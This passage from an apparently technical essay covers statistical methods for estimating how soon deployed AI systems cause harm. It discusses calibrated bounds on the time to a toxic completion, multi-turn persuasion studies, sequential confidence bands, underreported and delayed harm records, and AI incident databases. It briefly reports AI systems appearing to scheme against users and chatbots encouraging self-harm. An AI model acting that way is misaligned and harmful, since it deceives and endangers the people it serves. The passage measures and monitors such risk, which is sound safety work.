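3. Decide by lottery, with probability πᵢ for prompt i, whether to generate responses up to its limit or none at all.
4. For each candidate τ, estimate how often the waiting time falls short of the predicted quantile. Each tested prompt that gave an unsafe response before q(xᵢ, τ) counts as 1/πᵢ misses, and the total is divided by n.
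5. Take the largest τ at which the estimated miss rate is at most 10%, provided that it is also at most 10% at every smaller τ. The bound for a new prompt is its predicted quantile at that τ.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, each tested with probability 1/4, and 40 of them give an unsafe response before their predicted 10% point. The estimated miss rate is 40 × 4 / 1,000, or 16%. The model's predictions underestimated the risk, so the procedure moves to a smaller τ. A poor prediction model makes the bounds less informative, but the guarantee still holds.

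Step 3 randomly selects each prompt to be tested either up to its limit or not at all, because the estimator excludes prompts whose testing stopped short of the quantile, and the responses spent on them would be wasted. The probabilities πᵢ minimise the average weight for a given budget. When they are below 1, they are inversely proportional to the square root of the limit, so a prompt with a limit 100 times longer is one tenth as likely to be tested.

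For example, half the prompts might have a limit of 10 responses and the other half a limit of 1,000, with an average budget of 100 per prompt. If every prompt gets an equal share of the budget, those with the higher limit are tested with probability 0.10 and have a weight of 10. This leaves 45% of the budget unspent, because the other prompts can use at most 10 responses each. The optimised design tests the higher-limit prompts with probability 0.19, which reduces their weight to 5.3.

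Davidov and colleagues also tried a naive design that draws every prompt's limit from the same geometric distribution. With an average of ten responses per prompt, only about one draw in 34,000 reaches 100, so a few prompts would get very large weights.

Large weights weaken the guarantee. If γ is the largest possible weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data,

P(T_new ≥ bound) ≥ 0.90 − √( (2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n )

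This holds for any language model and any sample size. It also holds when responses to the same prompt depend on one another, provided that the prompts are independent draws from one population.

The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, completed each sentence from its first half, and an automatic classifier called Detoxify labelled the completions as toxic or not. The experiment used about 30 million responses, some 25 million of them to train the quantile model. The optimised design's coverage was close to the 90% target at every budget. The naive design gave invalid and unstable bounds when the budget was small. The uncalibrated quantile model's bounds were too cautious on these sentences but too optimistic on simulated data, so no fixed margin could have corrected both.

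The formal guarantee is lower than the measured coverage. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees 85.6% coverage. A largest weight of 10 would lower that to 72.4%.

Keeping the largest weight at 2 also limited every bound to twice the average budget, or 2,400 responses at the highest budget tested. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response each time has a true 10% point of about 105,000 responses. The method can therefore identify dangerous prompts, but it cannot show how safe the safest ones are.

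Davidov and colleagues name three limitations. First, the coverage is an average over all prompts. If one prompt in ten is dangerous, a bound that holds for 98% of harmless prompts and only 18% of dangerous ones still has 90% coverage. A vendor therefore cannot select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. Second, the experiment took the classifier's labels as the truth, although the classifier makes mistakes. Third, the prompts that users send can change after calibration.

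*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) deals with the changing prompts by updating the bound after every task. It gives an upper bound on the time until a software agent succeeds, but the censoring problem is the same. The next bounds become more cautious after a miss and less cautious after a bound that holds. When the lottery leaves a run unfinished, the update uses the model's predicted probability of a miss, and a correction on the finished runs keeps the feedback right on average even if that prediction is poor. On tasks from software engineering and two other areas, this method gave tighter bounds and coverage closer to the target than weighting alone. The guarantee applies to the average over the stream of tasks, so several bad bounds in a row are still possible after a sudden change. For rare harms the updates would also be slow, because checking a bound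 of 2,000 responses can take that many responses.

### First failures in conversation

Studies of dialogue use the simplest stopping rule, ending every conversation after the same number of turns. All weights are then 1 up to that turn, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is an ordinary proportion.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) counts a conversation as failed at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and stops at ten turns. The survival curves of the untrained models fell quickly, often below one half, while models trained with the paper's method stayed safe for longer. This was also true at other thresholds.

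*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) followed nine language models through 36,951 turns. Each conversation began with a question the model had answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages meant to talk it out of that answer, for instance by claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. The event was the first wrong answer, a much broader category than harm.

A sudden change of subject between two messages greatly increased the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift, the total distance the subject had moved since the start, appeared to protect the models. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as a conversation goes on. But cumulative drift can only grow while a conversation continues, so in a statistical model that uses each conversation's total, high drift may simply reflect a longer conversation. The paper's high-risk group, which it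 describes as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, also failed soonest, after a median of 4.2 turns, which adds to the doubt that drift is protective.

Li and colleagues also turned their survival model into an alarm that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns. On 140 held-out conversations, it warned of 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that never failed. About 87% of the conversations with an alarm failed, but that share is high partly because 63% of the test conversations failed. If only 1% failed, with the same detection and false alarm rates, about 4% of the conversations with an alarm would fail.

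### Why repeated looks break an ordinary band

A vendor who monitors a live system will recompute the curve as records arrive, but a band designed for a single analysis does not allow for repeated looks. Even at one fixed age, if an analyst computes a 95% interval at equally spaced points in a growing sample, the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is 14% after five looks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. The ratio of the estimation error to its standard error keeps fluctuating as the sample grows, and if the analyst never stops looking, it eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

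The problem also affects exact limits. Suppose a vendor wants to announce that fewer than 1% of deployments cause harm within a year. The vendor checks the record at each sample size in the table and makes the announcement as soon as the exact 95% upper limit falls below 1%. If the true figure is exactly 1%, the announcement is false.

| Deployments observed | Harms allowed | Chance of a false announcement by then |
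|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |

If the vendor can fix the number of looks in advance, the remedy is to divide the permitted error among them. With four looks and a 98.75% band at each, the chance that all four bands are right is at least 95%.

The usual tool for an unlimited number of looks is a bet. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each new deployment completing the year without harm, at odds that would be fair if F were 1%. Every harm-free deployment multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so after 299 of them it exceeds 20 units. If F really is 1% or more, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. This is Ville's inequality, which holds for any game that is not in the gambler's favour.

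The harm-free limit of roughly 3/n is therefore valid at every look, with no correction for repeated looks, as long as no harm has occurred. The vendor's rate of false announcements exceeds 5% because the vendor tries a second and third limit after the first has failed. A gambler who stakes everything has nothing left after the first harm, so monitoring that continues past it needs more cautious bets.

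### A band for every look and every age

Hultberg and colleagues spread the bets so that the gambler can test every point of the curve without being bankrupted by a harm. In the simplest case, the first-harm times arrive one at a time, and each splits an interval of ages in two. The gambler divides the stake on that interval between the two parts, and so must win more at each age in it to reach the same total. Each split therefore widens the band at those ages.

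Their bands do not require the deployments to share one failure curve. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability, given everything recorded about earlier deployments, that deployment i causes harm by age t. Nobody can estimate a single Fᵢ from one deployment, so the target is the average over the n deployments recorded so far:

F̄ₙ(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the guarantee is

P(Lₙ(t) ≤ F̄ₙ(t) ≤ Uₙ(t) for every n ≥ 1 and every t) ≥ 0.95

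If there were no splits and the analyst could choose the bet sizes perfectly, the half-width would equal that of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band. With 10,000 uncensored first-harm times from one distribution, a typical age has about 18 splits. The basic version of the band then extends about 3.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.4 for a single look. The ratio of the two widths grows slowly with the sample size n, because the basic band's width shrinks like √(ln n / n) and the single-look band's width shrinks like 1/√n.

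The width of the band depends on the order in which the first-harm times arrive. If each new time falls between the age of interest and the closest time already recorded, each one causes a split at that age and the band never becomes useful. A system whose first harms come steadily sooner could produce close to this pattern.

For right-censored records, one side of the band uses the same weights as the lottery example, and the censoring law may differ between deployments. The other side weights each deployment still under observation at age t by the inverse of its probability of remaining under observation until then. The band stays valid if the analyst caps the weights at a value fixed beforehand.

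If 299 deployments all complete the year without harm, this version gives an upper limit of about 3.0% for the average probability of harm, compared with 1.0% from the all-or-nothing bet. Reaching 1% with this version would take about 900 harm-free deployments. But it lets the analyst continue after a harm and gives upper and lower limits at every age.

Hultberg and colleagues demonstrate the censored band on 10,000 simulated lifetimes, 40% of them censored. In the simulation, a series of early events makes the next subjects more likely to be high-risk, a kind of feedback that ordinary survival bands assume is absent. The evidence for coverage is the proof, since a single simulation run can't establish it.

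### What the average means for a system that keeps changing

Suppose 400 deployments run a version with a 2% probability of harm within a year, and the next 100 run an update with an 8% probability. The average over all 500 is 3.2%. An insurer who covered all of them can use that figure, because it corresponds to the 16 harms expected in the portfolio. But it badly understates the risk to the next customer, which is 8%. Even after 1,200 deployments of the update, the average would be only 6.5%. A confidence band for the average can therefore contain it at every look while the current risk lies far outside the band.

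Subtracting the old records does not solve this. The average for the last 100 deployments is five times the average for all 500 minus four times the average for the first 400. If the averages for the 500 and the 400 can each be off by three percentage points, the result can be off by 27 points.

The average also hides dependence between deployments. Suppose that 50 deployments share a possible flaw, so that either all of them cause harm within a year or none does, and the probability of the flaw is 6%. Once the first outcome is known, the probability for each of the other 49 is either 100% or zero. The average over the 50 therefore ends at either 98.1% or 0.1%, far from the 6% that a customer would have wanted to know beforehand. The guarantee holds under any dependence on earlier outcomes because the target changes with those outcomes.

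The order of the records also matters. A deployment that causes harm in month 2 has a complete record long before one that runs safely for a year. If records enter the analysis as soon as they are complete, the harmful ones come first and the average starts far too high. The analyst should fix the order in advance, for example by start date, and wait for each deployment's assigned period to end. This wait delays every look by up to a year.

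Alternatively, the analyst can start a new band at each update and keep the overall error at 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on. But each new band starts with no data. Even if one version were allowed the full 5% error, 30 harm-free deployments would show only that its probability of harm is below 9.5%.

Some systems make lasting changes to themselves based on experience. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every such change as a repair that requires new testing. If a system changes daily, no version will run long enough to have its own confidence band, and the records can support only an average over past versions.

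## Unreported harms are not censored harms

All the bands so far assume that the harm indicator in the records is correct. A tester who watches each run can rely on it, but an analyst who depends on customers to report their own harms cannot tell whether a customer sent no report because nothing happened or because nobody noticed the harm.

### A false record, not an incomplete one

A censored deployment is known to have caused no harm up to a certain date, and only its later history is missing, whereas a silent deployment may already have caused unreported harm. This difference appears in the pairs (Z, δ), where Z is the time observed and δ = 1 marks a harm.

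| What happened | Correct record | Record in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Customer left in month 7, no harm | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |
| Harm in month 5, reported | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Harm in month 5, never reported, still running in month 12 | (5, 1) | (12, 0) |

The third record distorts the estimate by omitting a harm in month 5 and by keeping the deployment in the risk set as a survivor for seven more months.

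Silence is also worse than censoring if the analyst makes no assumptions. In the running example, Peterson's bounds on the probability of harm by month 10 are 4% and 61%. The upper bound is no higher because the 39 deployments still under observation are known to have caused no harm. If those 39 are merely silent, any of them may have caused harm too, and the upper bound is 100%. Peterson's two bounds were equal at month 2, before any deployment had left observation, but with silent deployments the upper bound is 100% then too.

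Cancer registries have a similar problem. German registries learn of deaths by matching patients to death notifications, and when a match fails, for example because of a misspelt name, the patient stays recorded as alive. Dahm, Barnes and Kraywinkel (2023), in *Detection of missed deaths in cancer registry data*, call these people "seemingly immortal patients". Their algorithm classified only 0.9% of all deaths as missed, but counting those patients as alive put 20-year relative survival, which compares patients with the general population of the same age and sex, at 140%. Excluding them lowered it to 51%. A missed death has little effect on the estimate in the first years, but the immortal patients never leave the risk set, and after two decades they make up a large share of the oldest survivors.

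This error can be small. *Survival of Adults with Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* cites a check in two German registries, where listing emigrated patients as alive, instead of censoring them when they left, raised apparent survival by less than one percentage point. But those registries miss few deaths, while harm records may miss most harms.

### What the reported curve estimates

Let p be the reporting probability, the chance that a harm which occurred enters the data at all. Suppose first that harms can recur in a deployment, that an unreported harm leaves the hazard unchanged, and that each harm enters the data independently with probability p. In a short interval dt, a deployment causes harm with probability h(t)dt and causes a harm that somebody reports with probability p·h(t)dt. The first reported harm therefore has hazard p·h(t), and

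reported H(t) = p·H(t)

reported S(t) = exp(−p·H(t)) = S(t)^p

The analyst recovers the true curve by dividing the cumulative hazard by p. If p is 0.25 in the running example, the estimated H(10) rises from 0.060 to 0.242 and S(10) falls from 0.941 to 0.785. The lower limit of the fixed-width band falls from 0.875 to 0.587. An insurer who had priced for a 6% probability of harm within ten months, with an upper limit of 12.5%, would face an estimated probability of 21%, with an upper limit of 41%.

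Now suppose that each deployment can cause only one harm, perhaps because the operator quietly fixes the fault. A deployment whose single harm goes unreported will never produce a report, so

reported F(t) = p·F(t)

With p = 0.25, the estimate for month 10 becomes 4 × 5.9%, or 23.6%. The two cases hardly differ while harm is rare, but they diverge over longer periods. Every deployment eventually produces a report if harms recur, whereas the reported curve levels off at p if they do not. With a constant hazard of 0.02 a month, 91% of deployments have caused harm after ten years, while the reported curve stands at 23% and has almost stopped rising. Somebody who mistook it for the curve of all harms would conclude that three-quarters of deployments are permanently safe. Although the true hazard is constant, the reported hazard also falls by almost two-thirds in the first five years.

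The second formula also applies to recurring harms if reporting depends on the organisation rather than the harm. If a quarter of organisations report everything and the rest report nothing, the reported curve again levels off at a quarter. Dividing by p is then correct only if the two groups are equally risky, but organisations that report everything may well be more careful in other ways.

Underreporting raises the upper limit on F by a factor of 1/p. The limit was 1% after 299 deployments with no harms. If we know only that no harms were *reported*, and p = 0.25, the limit is 4%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 1,200 deployments.

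The records are not enough to determine p, because a system that causes few harms, most of them reported, can produce the same data as a system that causes many harms, few of them reported.

### More data, worse coverage

Like dependent censoring, unreported harms move a band's centre without widening it, so coverage gets worse as the sample grows. Suppose 12% of deployments cause harm within ten months, but harm is reported for only half of those. An analyst who follows every deployment for the full ten months would record harm in about 6% of them, and would base an exact 95% interval for the ten-month risk on that figure.

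| Deployments | Chance that the interval contains the true 12% |
|---|---|
| 25 | over 99% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 400 | 1% |

With 25 deployments, the interval is wide enough to contain both the true figure and the false one, but with 400 it almost always excludes the true figure. A band for the whole curve is wider, so it takes slightly more deployments to exclude the true figure, but it converges on the same false one.

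### How likely a harm is to be reported

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public database as six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system failed, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If each filter lets through 80% of the harms that reach it, only 26% get into the database. An insurer whose customers notify it directly avoids the last two filters, but at the same rate it would still learn of only 41% of harms.

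Medical researchers have measured reporting probabilities by comparing voluntary reports with hospital or health-system records. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* searched the health records of Spain's Valencia region for cases of a rare nerve disorder serious enough to put people in hospital. Doctors and patients had reported only 27.5% of the cases that followed vaccination as suspected side effects, which is close to the 0.25 in the worked example.

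Other figures vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, the figure for severe skin reactions was 71.6%. In the running example, an analyst who considered this whole range possible for AI harms could only place the probability of harm within ten months between 8% and 78%. Limiting the definition of harm to severe cases probably raises p, since such cases are harder to overlook, but the Canadian figure shows that even severe cases can go mostly unreported.

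Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI systems in general. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected public posts on X about AI systems that appeared to scheme against their users, gives several reasons why people may not report such behaviour, including that professional developers may be bound by confidentiality and less technical users may not recognise what they are seeing. It concludes that outsiders cannot determine how many incidents go unreported without the developers' internal monitoring data. Companies also seldom disclose incidents to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the company had reported the incident in 1.7% of cases.

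### What public incident databases count

Three public collections supply most of the data on AI incidents. Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit mainly news articles, which human editors group into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. The third, AIAAIC, accepts both incidents and controversies, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the AIM held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. After removing duplicates and reports without harm, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents across all three, from January 2016 to early September 2026.

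None of these totals counts harms, let alone first harms. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that the AIID also accepts near harms, such as Uber's test cars running red lights. One entry can also cover many harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse large numbers of families of fraud over a period with no clear beginning. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise count a continuing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident.

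An event can also be counted more than once. The AIM processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the event may start a second entry for it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that repositories may log related events separately, so its totals count reported incidents, not distinct failures. It adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are likely to be under-counted because they rarely produce an event to report.

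Mengesha and colleagues show how much the number of entries can differ from the number of harms. They asked in how many conversations Americans had sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot had encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
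| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual AIM cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with such a response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Two of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 account for nearly all the harms in that column. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. The AIM's 77 entries, by contrast, reduce to three cases. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in them as medium. But the gap is so large that even a tenfold error would hardly matter.

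More fundamentally, incident databases alone are not enough to estimate a survival curve. They list harms but not the deployments that caused none, so they give dⱼ but not nⱼ, the number at risk. The analyst needs a separate list of deployments, and can then search the databases for harms those deployments caused.

### Press reports against mandatory reports

Driverless cars in California are a rare case in which press-based records can be checked against mandatory ones. State law requires every company that tests such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents. The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions a month.

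The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Late reports do not explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. A search for sudden changes in level found five in the mandatory reports and three in the press-based ones, and only two coincided. The state's figures shifted in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 with no matching shift in the AIID.

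Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's κ of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They report a period of 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span 74 months. The percentages fit a total of 85, so the dates may be wrong.

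The κ makes the AIID look worse than it is. The AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, which puts those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state's series never enters that phase, so the two series had to differ in all 46 months, which make up almost two-thirds of all the disagreements.

The correlation is more informative, although it would not be close to 1 even if every collision had the same chance of being reported. If collisions averaged 8 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each had an independent 8% chance of reaching the press, the correlation would be about 0.46. The observed 0.123 is well below that, which suggests that the press did not cover a steady share of collisions. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because the mandatory reports include minor bumps and the AIID's vehicle incidents include Tesla cars under human supervision.

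### When attention changes

If p changes over time, the reported hazard is p(t)·h(t), and no single correction factor restores the curve. Suppose all deployments start in January with a constant hazard of 0.02 a month, and each harm has a 10% chance of entering the data until the end of June. Then a fatal accident makes headlines, and the chance rises to 40%.

| Month | True H | Reported H | Reported H divided by 0.25 |
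|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.060 | 0.240 |

Dividing by the year's average reporting probability, 0.25, gives the correct total at month 12, but the corrected figure for month 6 is still 60% too low. The analyst would report that 5% of deployments cause harm within about six months, when the true time is two and a half months, and that the risk quadruples in the summer, although the true risk does not change. If deployments start on different dates, the apparent jump comes at a different age in each one, so the combined data show a gradual rise, which is harder to recognise as an artefact.

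Drug-safety data show signs of the same effect. In Valencia, the reported share differed strikingly between types of COVID-19 vaccine, and the study suggests that doctors paid more attention to the type already linked to blood clots. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib* warns that media coverage can lead to over-reporting of some side effects. Comparisons between countries are also risky. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* gives rates of reported Guillain–Barré syndrome after the same vaccine ranging from 0.93 to 11.59 per million doses across countries. This twelvefold difference probably has more to do with reporting than with the vaccine.

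Stable under-reporting is less damaging, because p cancels when the analyst divides one reported hazard by another:

p·H₂(t) / (p·H₁(t)) = H₂(t) / H₁(t)

If the reported cumulative hazard at month 10 is 0.060 for last year's customers and 0.030 for this year's, and p is the same for both, the risk has halved, whether p is 0.9 or 0.09. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they classify trends rather than levels. The vendor can then say that the system has improved, but not how safe it is. The comparison fails if p changes, because the same two figures would also appear if the risk had stayed constant and customers had become half as likely to report harm.

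The chatbot figures show how a changing p can mislead. From 2024 to 2025, matching AIID entries rose sixfold and AIM entries almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7. The number of conversations in which people sought such support tripled, so the estimated risk per conversation fell by about 45%. Judging by the raw counts alone, a reader would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put only 59% of the weight on the favourable reading, in which harm per conversation fell and exposure rose. They put 10% on the opposite reading and treat the rest as unclassifiable.

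### Dividing by a range for p

The simplest remedy is to choose a range for p and apply both ends. The table assumes that harms can recur.

| Reporting probability | Estimated F(10) | Upper limit, fixed-width band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 23.4% |
| 0.25 | 21.5% | 41.3% |
| 0.1 | 45.3% | 73.6% |

The analyst takes the lower limit from the largest plausible p and the upper limit from the smallest. The combined band keeps its coverage if the range for p contains the true value, as with the range for ρ. With only four harms, the beta product interval is a better starting point than the fixed-width band. If p is between 0.25 and 0.5, the interval changes from 1.5% to 16.9% into 3% to 52%.

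This correction requires that p does not depend on the deployment's age or risk. It also ignores false reports, although the AIID accepts alleged harms. The analyst has to remove any entries describing harms that never happened or that don't meet the analyst's definition before dividing, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies their number by four.

### Censoring at the last verified date

An analyst who can contact the organisations can treat silence as ordinary censoring at the date of the last answer. If an operator confirms in month 6 that the system has caused no harm and then says nothing more, the correct record is (6, 0). This holds only if the operator's answer is true and the date of the last answer is unrelated to later harm. The second condition fails if an organisation stops returning calls because something has gone wrong.

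The analyst must apply the cut-off to reported harms as well as to deployments with no new report. Suppose that all 100 operators confirm in month 6 that their systems have caused no harm. Two of them then report harms, in months 8 and 9, and the other 98 have not yet been in touch. If the analyst censors the 98 at month 6 but counts the two harms, only two deployments remain at risk after month 6 and both cause harm, so the estimated survival curve drops to zero. The analyst has to ask every operator again before counting the two harms.

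### Auditing a random sample

An audit can measure p directly. Suppose the analyst searches the logs of a random 24 of the 96 silent deployments in the running example and finds that three caused harm. Each audited deployment represents four, so about 12 of the 96 caused harm. Adding the four reported harms gives a total of about 16, so p is about 4/16, or 0.25. The audit also gives the dates of the three harms it found, and the analyst can add these to the curve with a weight of four each, as in the lottery for observation periods.

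A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 24 runs from 2.7% to 32.4%, which puts p between about 0.11 and 0.57. But this range is measured, and it does not assume that p is constant, because the auditor looks for every harm regardless of its age or news value. It does assume that the deployments are chosen at random, that none of them can refuse, and that the audit finds every harm. If the logs are incomplete, the audit misses harms and overstates p.

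### Overlapping sources

When no source is complete, the overlap between two of them can indicate how much both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, for counting animals. If a harms appear in both sources, b only in the first and c only in the second, and the sources are independent, then

estimated number missing from both = b·c / a

*Guillain-Barré Syndrome Surveillance during National Influenza Vaccination Campaign, New York, USA, 2009* gives case counts from two systems, a network of clinicians and hospital records. 81 cases appeared in both, 10 only in the network, and 49 only in hospital records. The formula adds 10 × 49 / 81, or about 6 cases missed by both, to the 140 known cases. The network's estimated reporting probability is then 91/146, or 62%.

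The result depends on recognising when both sources record the same case. If the investigators had failed to match 20 of the 81 shared cases, the estimated total would have risen from 146 to 194. Incident databases have no common identifier for a harm, and Allmendinger and colleagues had to use language models to decide which entries described the same event. The method also needs far more than four harms. If two sources share two of the four and each has one of its own, the estimated number missing from both is one half, but it rises to two if they share only one.

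Even a good estimate of how many harms went unreported doesn't show when they happened. The analyst must either assume that unreported harms have the same timing as reported ones or estimate their number separately for each stretch of the curve. The size of each unreported harm is also unknown, so *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both the number of unrecorded incidents and the death toll of each.

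Dependence between the sources is the most serious threat. If a harm that reaches one source is more likely to reach the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too small. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this on AI agents, counting their actions rather than harms. Each run replayed recorded agent sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the components that delivered two activity logs. A third record, the final state of the environment, showed the effects of actions unless something later overwrote them. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in no record.

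With all three records, the 95% interval for the number of actions contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, mostly because of timing, and counting those as misses lowers the figure to 269 of 300. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs were missing the same stretch of time and their overlap did not show the gap.

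Theodoro also simulated a subtler failure, in which the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that could not be seen in the final state. Coverage fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so the result gave no sign of the problem. An analyst therefore has to look at how the sources work, rather than at the estimate, to judge whether they are independent.

The AIID and the AIM probably resemble the two activity logs. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to draw on largely the same news sources, so a harm that no journalist covers is missing from both, and capture–recapture between them would miss it too. A source that does not depend on the press, such as insurance claims or a hospital's own records, would reveal more unreported harms than a third collection of news stories.

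## Late reports and uncertain dates

Many harms are reported only after a delay. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, give the example of Marriott, a hotel company whose major cyber incident of 2014 became public in 2018. An analyst who stopped collecting data in 2016 would have recorded Marriott as free of incidents. At the time of any analysis, the reports still to come are mainly about recent harms, so a system can seem to have recently become safer.

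### Right truncation

A harm is on record only if its reporting delay is no longer than the time between the harm and the analysis. A harm from a week ago is included only if someone reported it within a week, while one from three years ago could have taken up to three years to be reported. The records therefore miss more of the recent harms, which makes the latest part of the curve look too safe, and the recorded delays are too short on average.

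The delay between a harm and its report cannot be measured until the report arrives, so unreported harms are missing from the data on delays. Statisticians call this right truncation. It is easy to confuse with right-censoring, where a case is already in the data but its second event, in this case the report, has not yet happened (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*). The deployment itself is usually on a customer list, so it wrongly counts as harm-free until the report arrives.

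In the following example, half of all harms enter the data in the quarter they occur, 20% one quarter later, 20% two quarters later and 10% three quarters later. The analysis takes place at the end of the fourth quarter, and the numbers follow these shares exactly.

| Quarter of harm | Harms that occurred | Reported in the same quarter | One later | Two later | Three later | On record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
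| 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 8 | – | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 12 | – | – | 42 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | – | – | – | 40 |

Harms rose by 20 every quarter, although they appear to level off in the last column. Half of all harms are reported in the quarter they occur, but an analyst who used only the 138 reports received would estimate 72%, because 100 of them came in the same quarter as the harm. The error is larger when harms are increasing, because more of them are recent. With a steady 50 harms a quarter, the estimate would be 65%.

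### Estimating the delay in reversed time

The standard remedy starts with the longest delay and works backwards. Let G(d) be the share of harms that enter the data within a delay d. The analyst estimates it in three steps:

1. Only harms from quarter 1 are old enough to show a delay of three quarters. Two of their 20 reports took that long, so G(2) = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.
2. Harms from quarters 1 and 2 are old enough to show a delay of two quarters. Of their 54 reports with a delay of at most two quarters, 12 took exactly two, so G(1) = 0.9 × (1 − 12/54) = 0.7.
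3. Harms from quarters 1 to 3 have 84 reports with a delay of at most one quarter, and 24 of those took exactly one, so G(0) = 0.7 × (1 − 24/84) = 0.5.

In general,

G(d − 1) = G(d) · (1 − m_d / M_d)

where m_d counts the reports with a delay of exactly d and M_d those with a delay of at most d, both among harms that occurred at least d before the analysis. Every harm in the fraction has had time to show a delay of d, so truncation does not distort it. The result is a Kaplan–Meier estimate run backwards.

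Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola applied this idea to AIDS data in 1988. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) extended it to delays that depend on measured characteristics. Insurers need the same calculation for claims they already owe but have not yet heard about. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (Hiabu, Hofman and Pittarello, 2023) estimates the reversed hazard for these claims with a Cox model, a neural network or decision trees.

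To correct a count, the analyst divides it by the share of harms of that age already on record:

corrected count = reported count / G(a)

The corrected counts are 40/0.5 = 80 for the fourth quarter, 42/0.7 = 60 for the third and 36/0.9 = 40 for the second, which are the true figures. When Sangari and Dallal made this correction to a database of cyber incidents, an apparent decline in recent months became an increase.

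Sangari and Dallal's data also show how the method can fail when delays change over time. They fitted a mixture of short and long delays to successive two-year windows, and the average short delay rose from under 60 days before 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018. When they used data up to the end of 2017 to predict how many incidents would be on record a year later, the predictions for the most recent months were too low. Predictions from data up to the end of 2018 were generally too high.

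The method that Charniga and colleagues recommend for outbreaks performed poorly in simulations that combined very rapid growth with long delays. An AI product would be similar if its use doubled every few months and its harms took a year to surface.

### Late reports and absent ones

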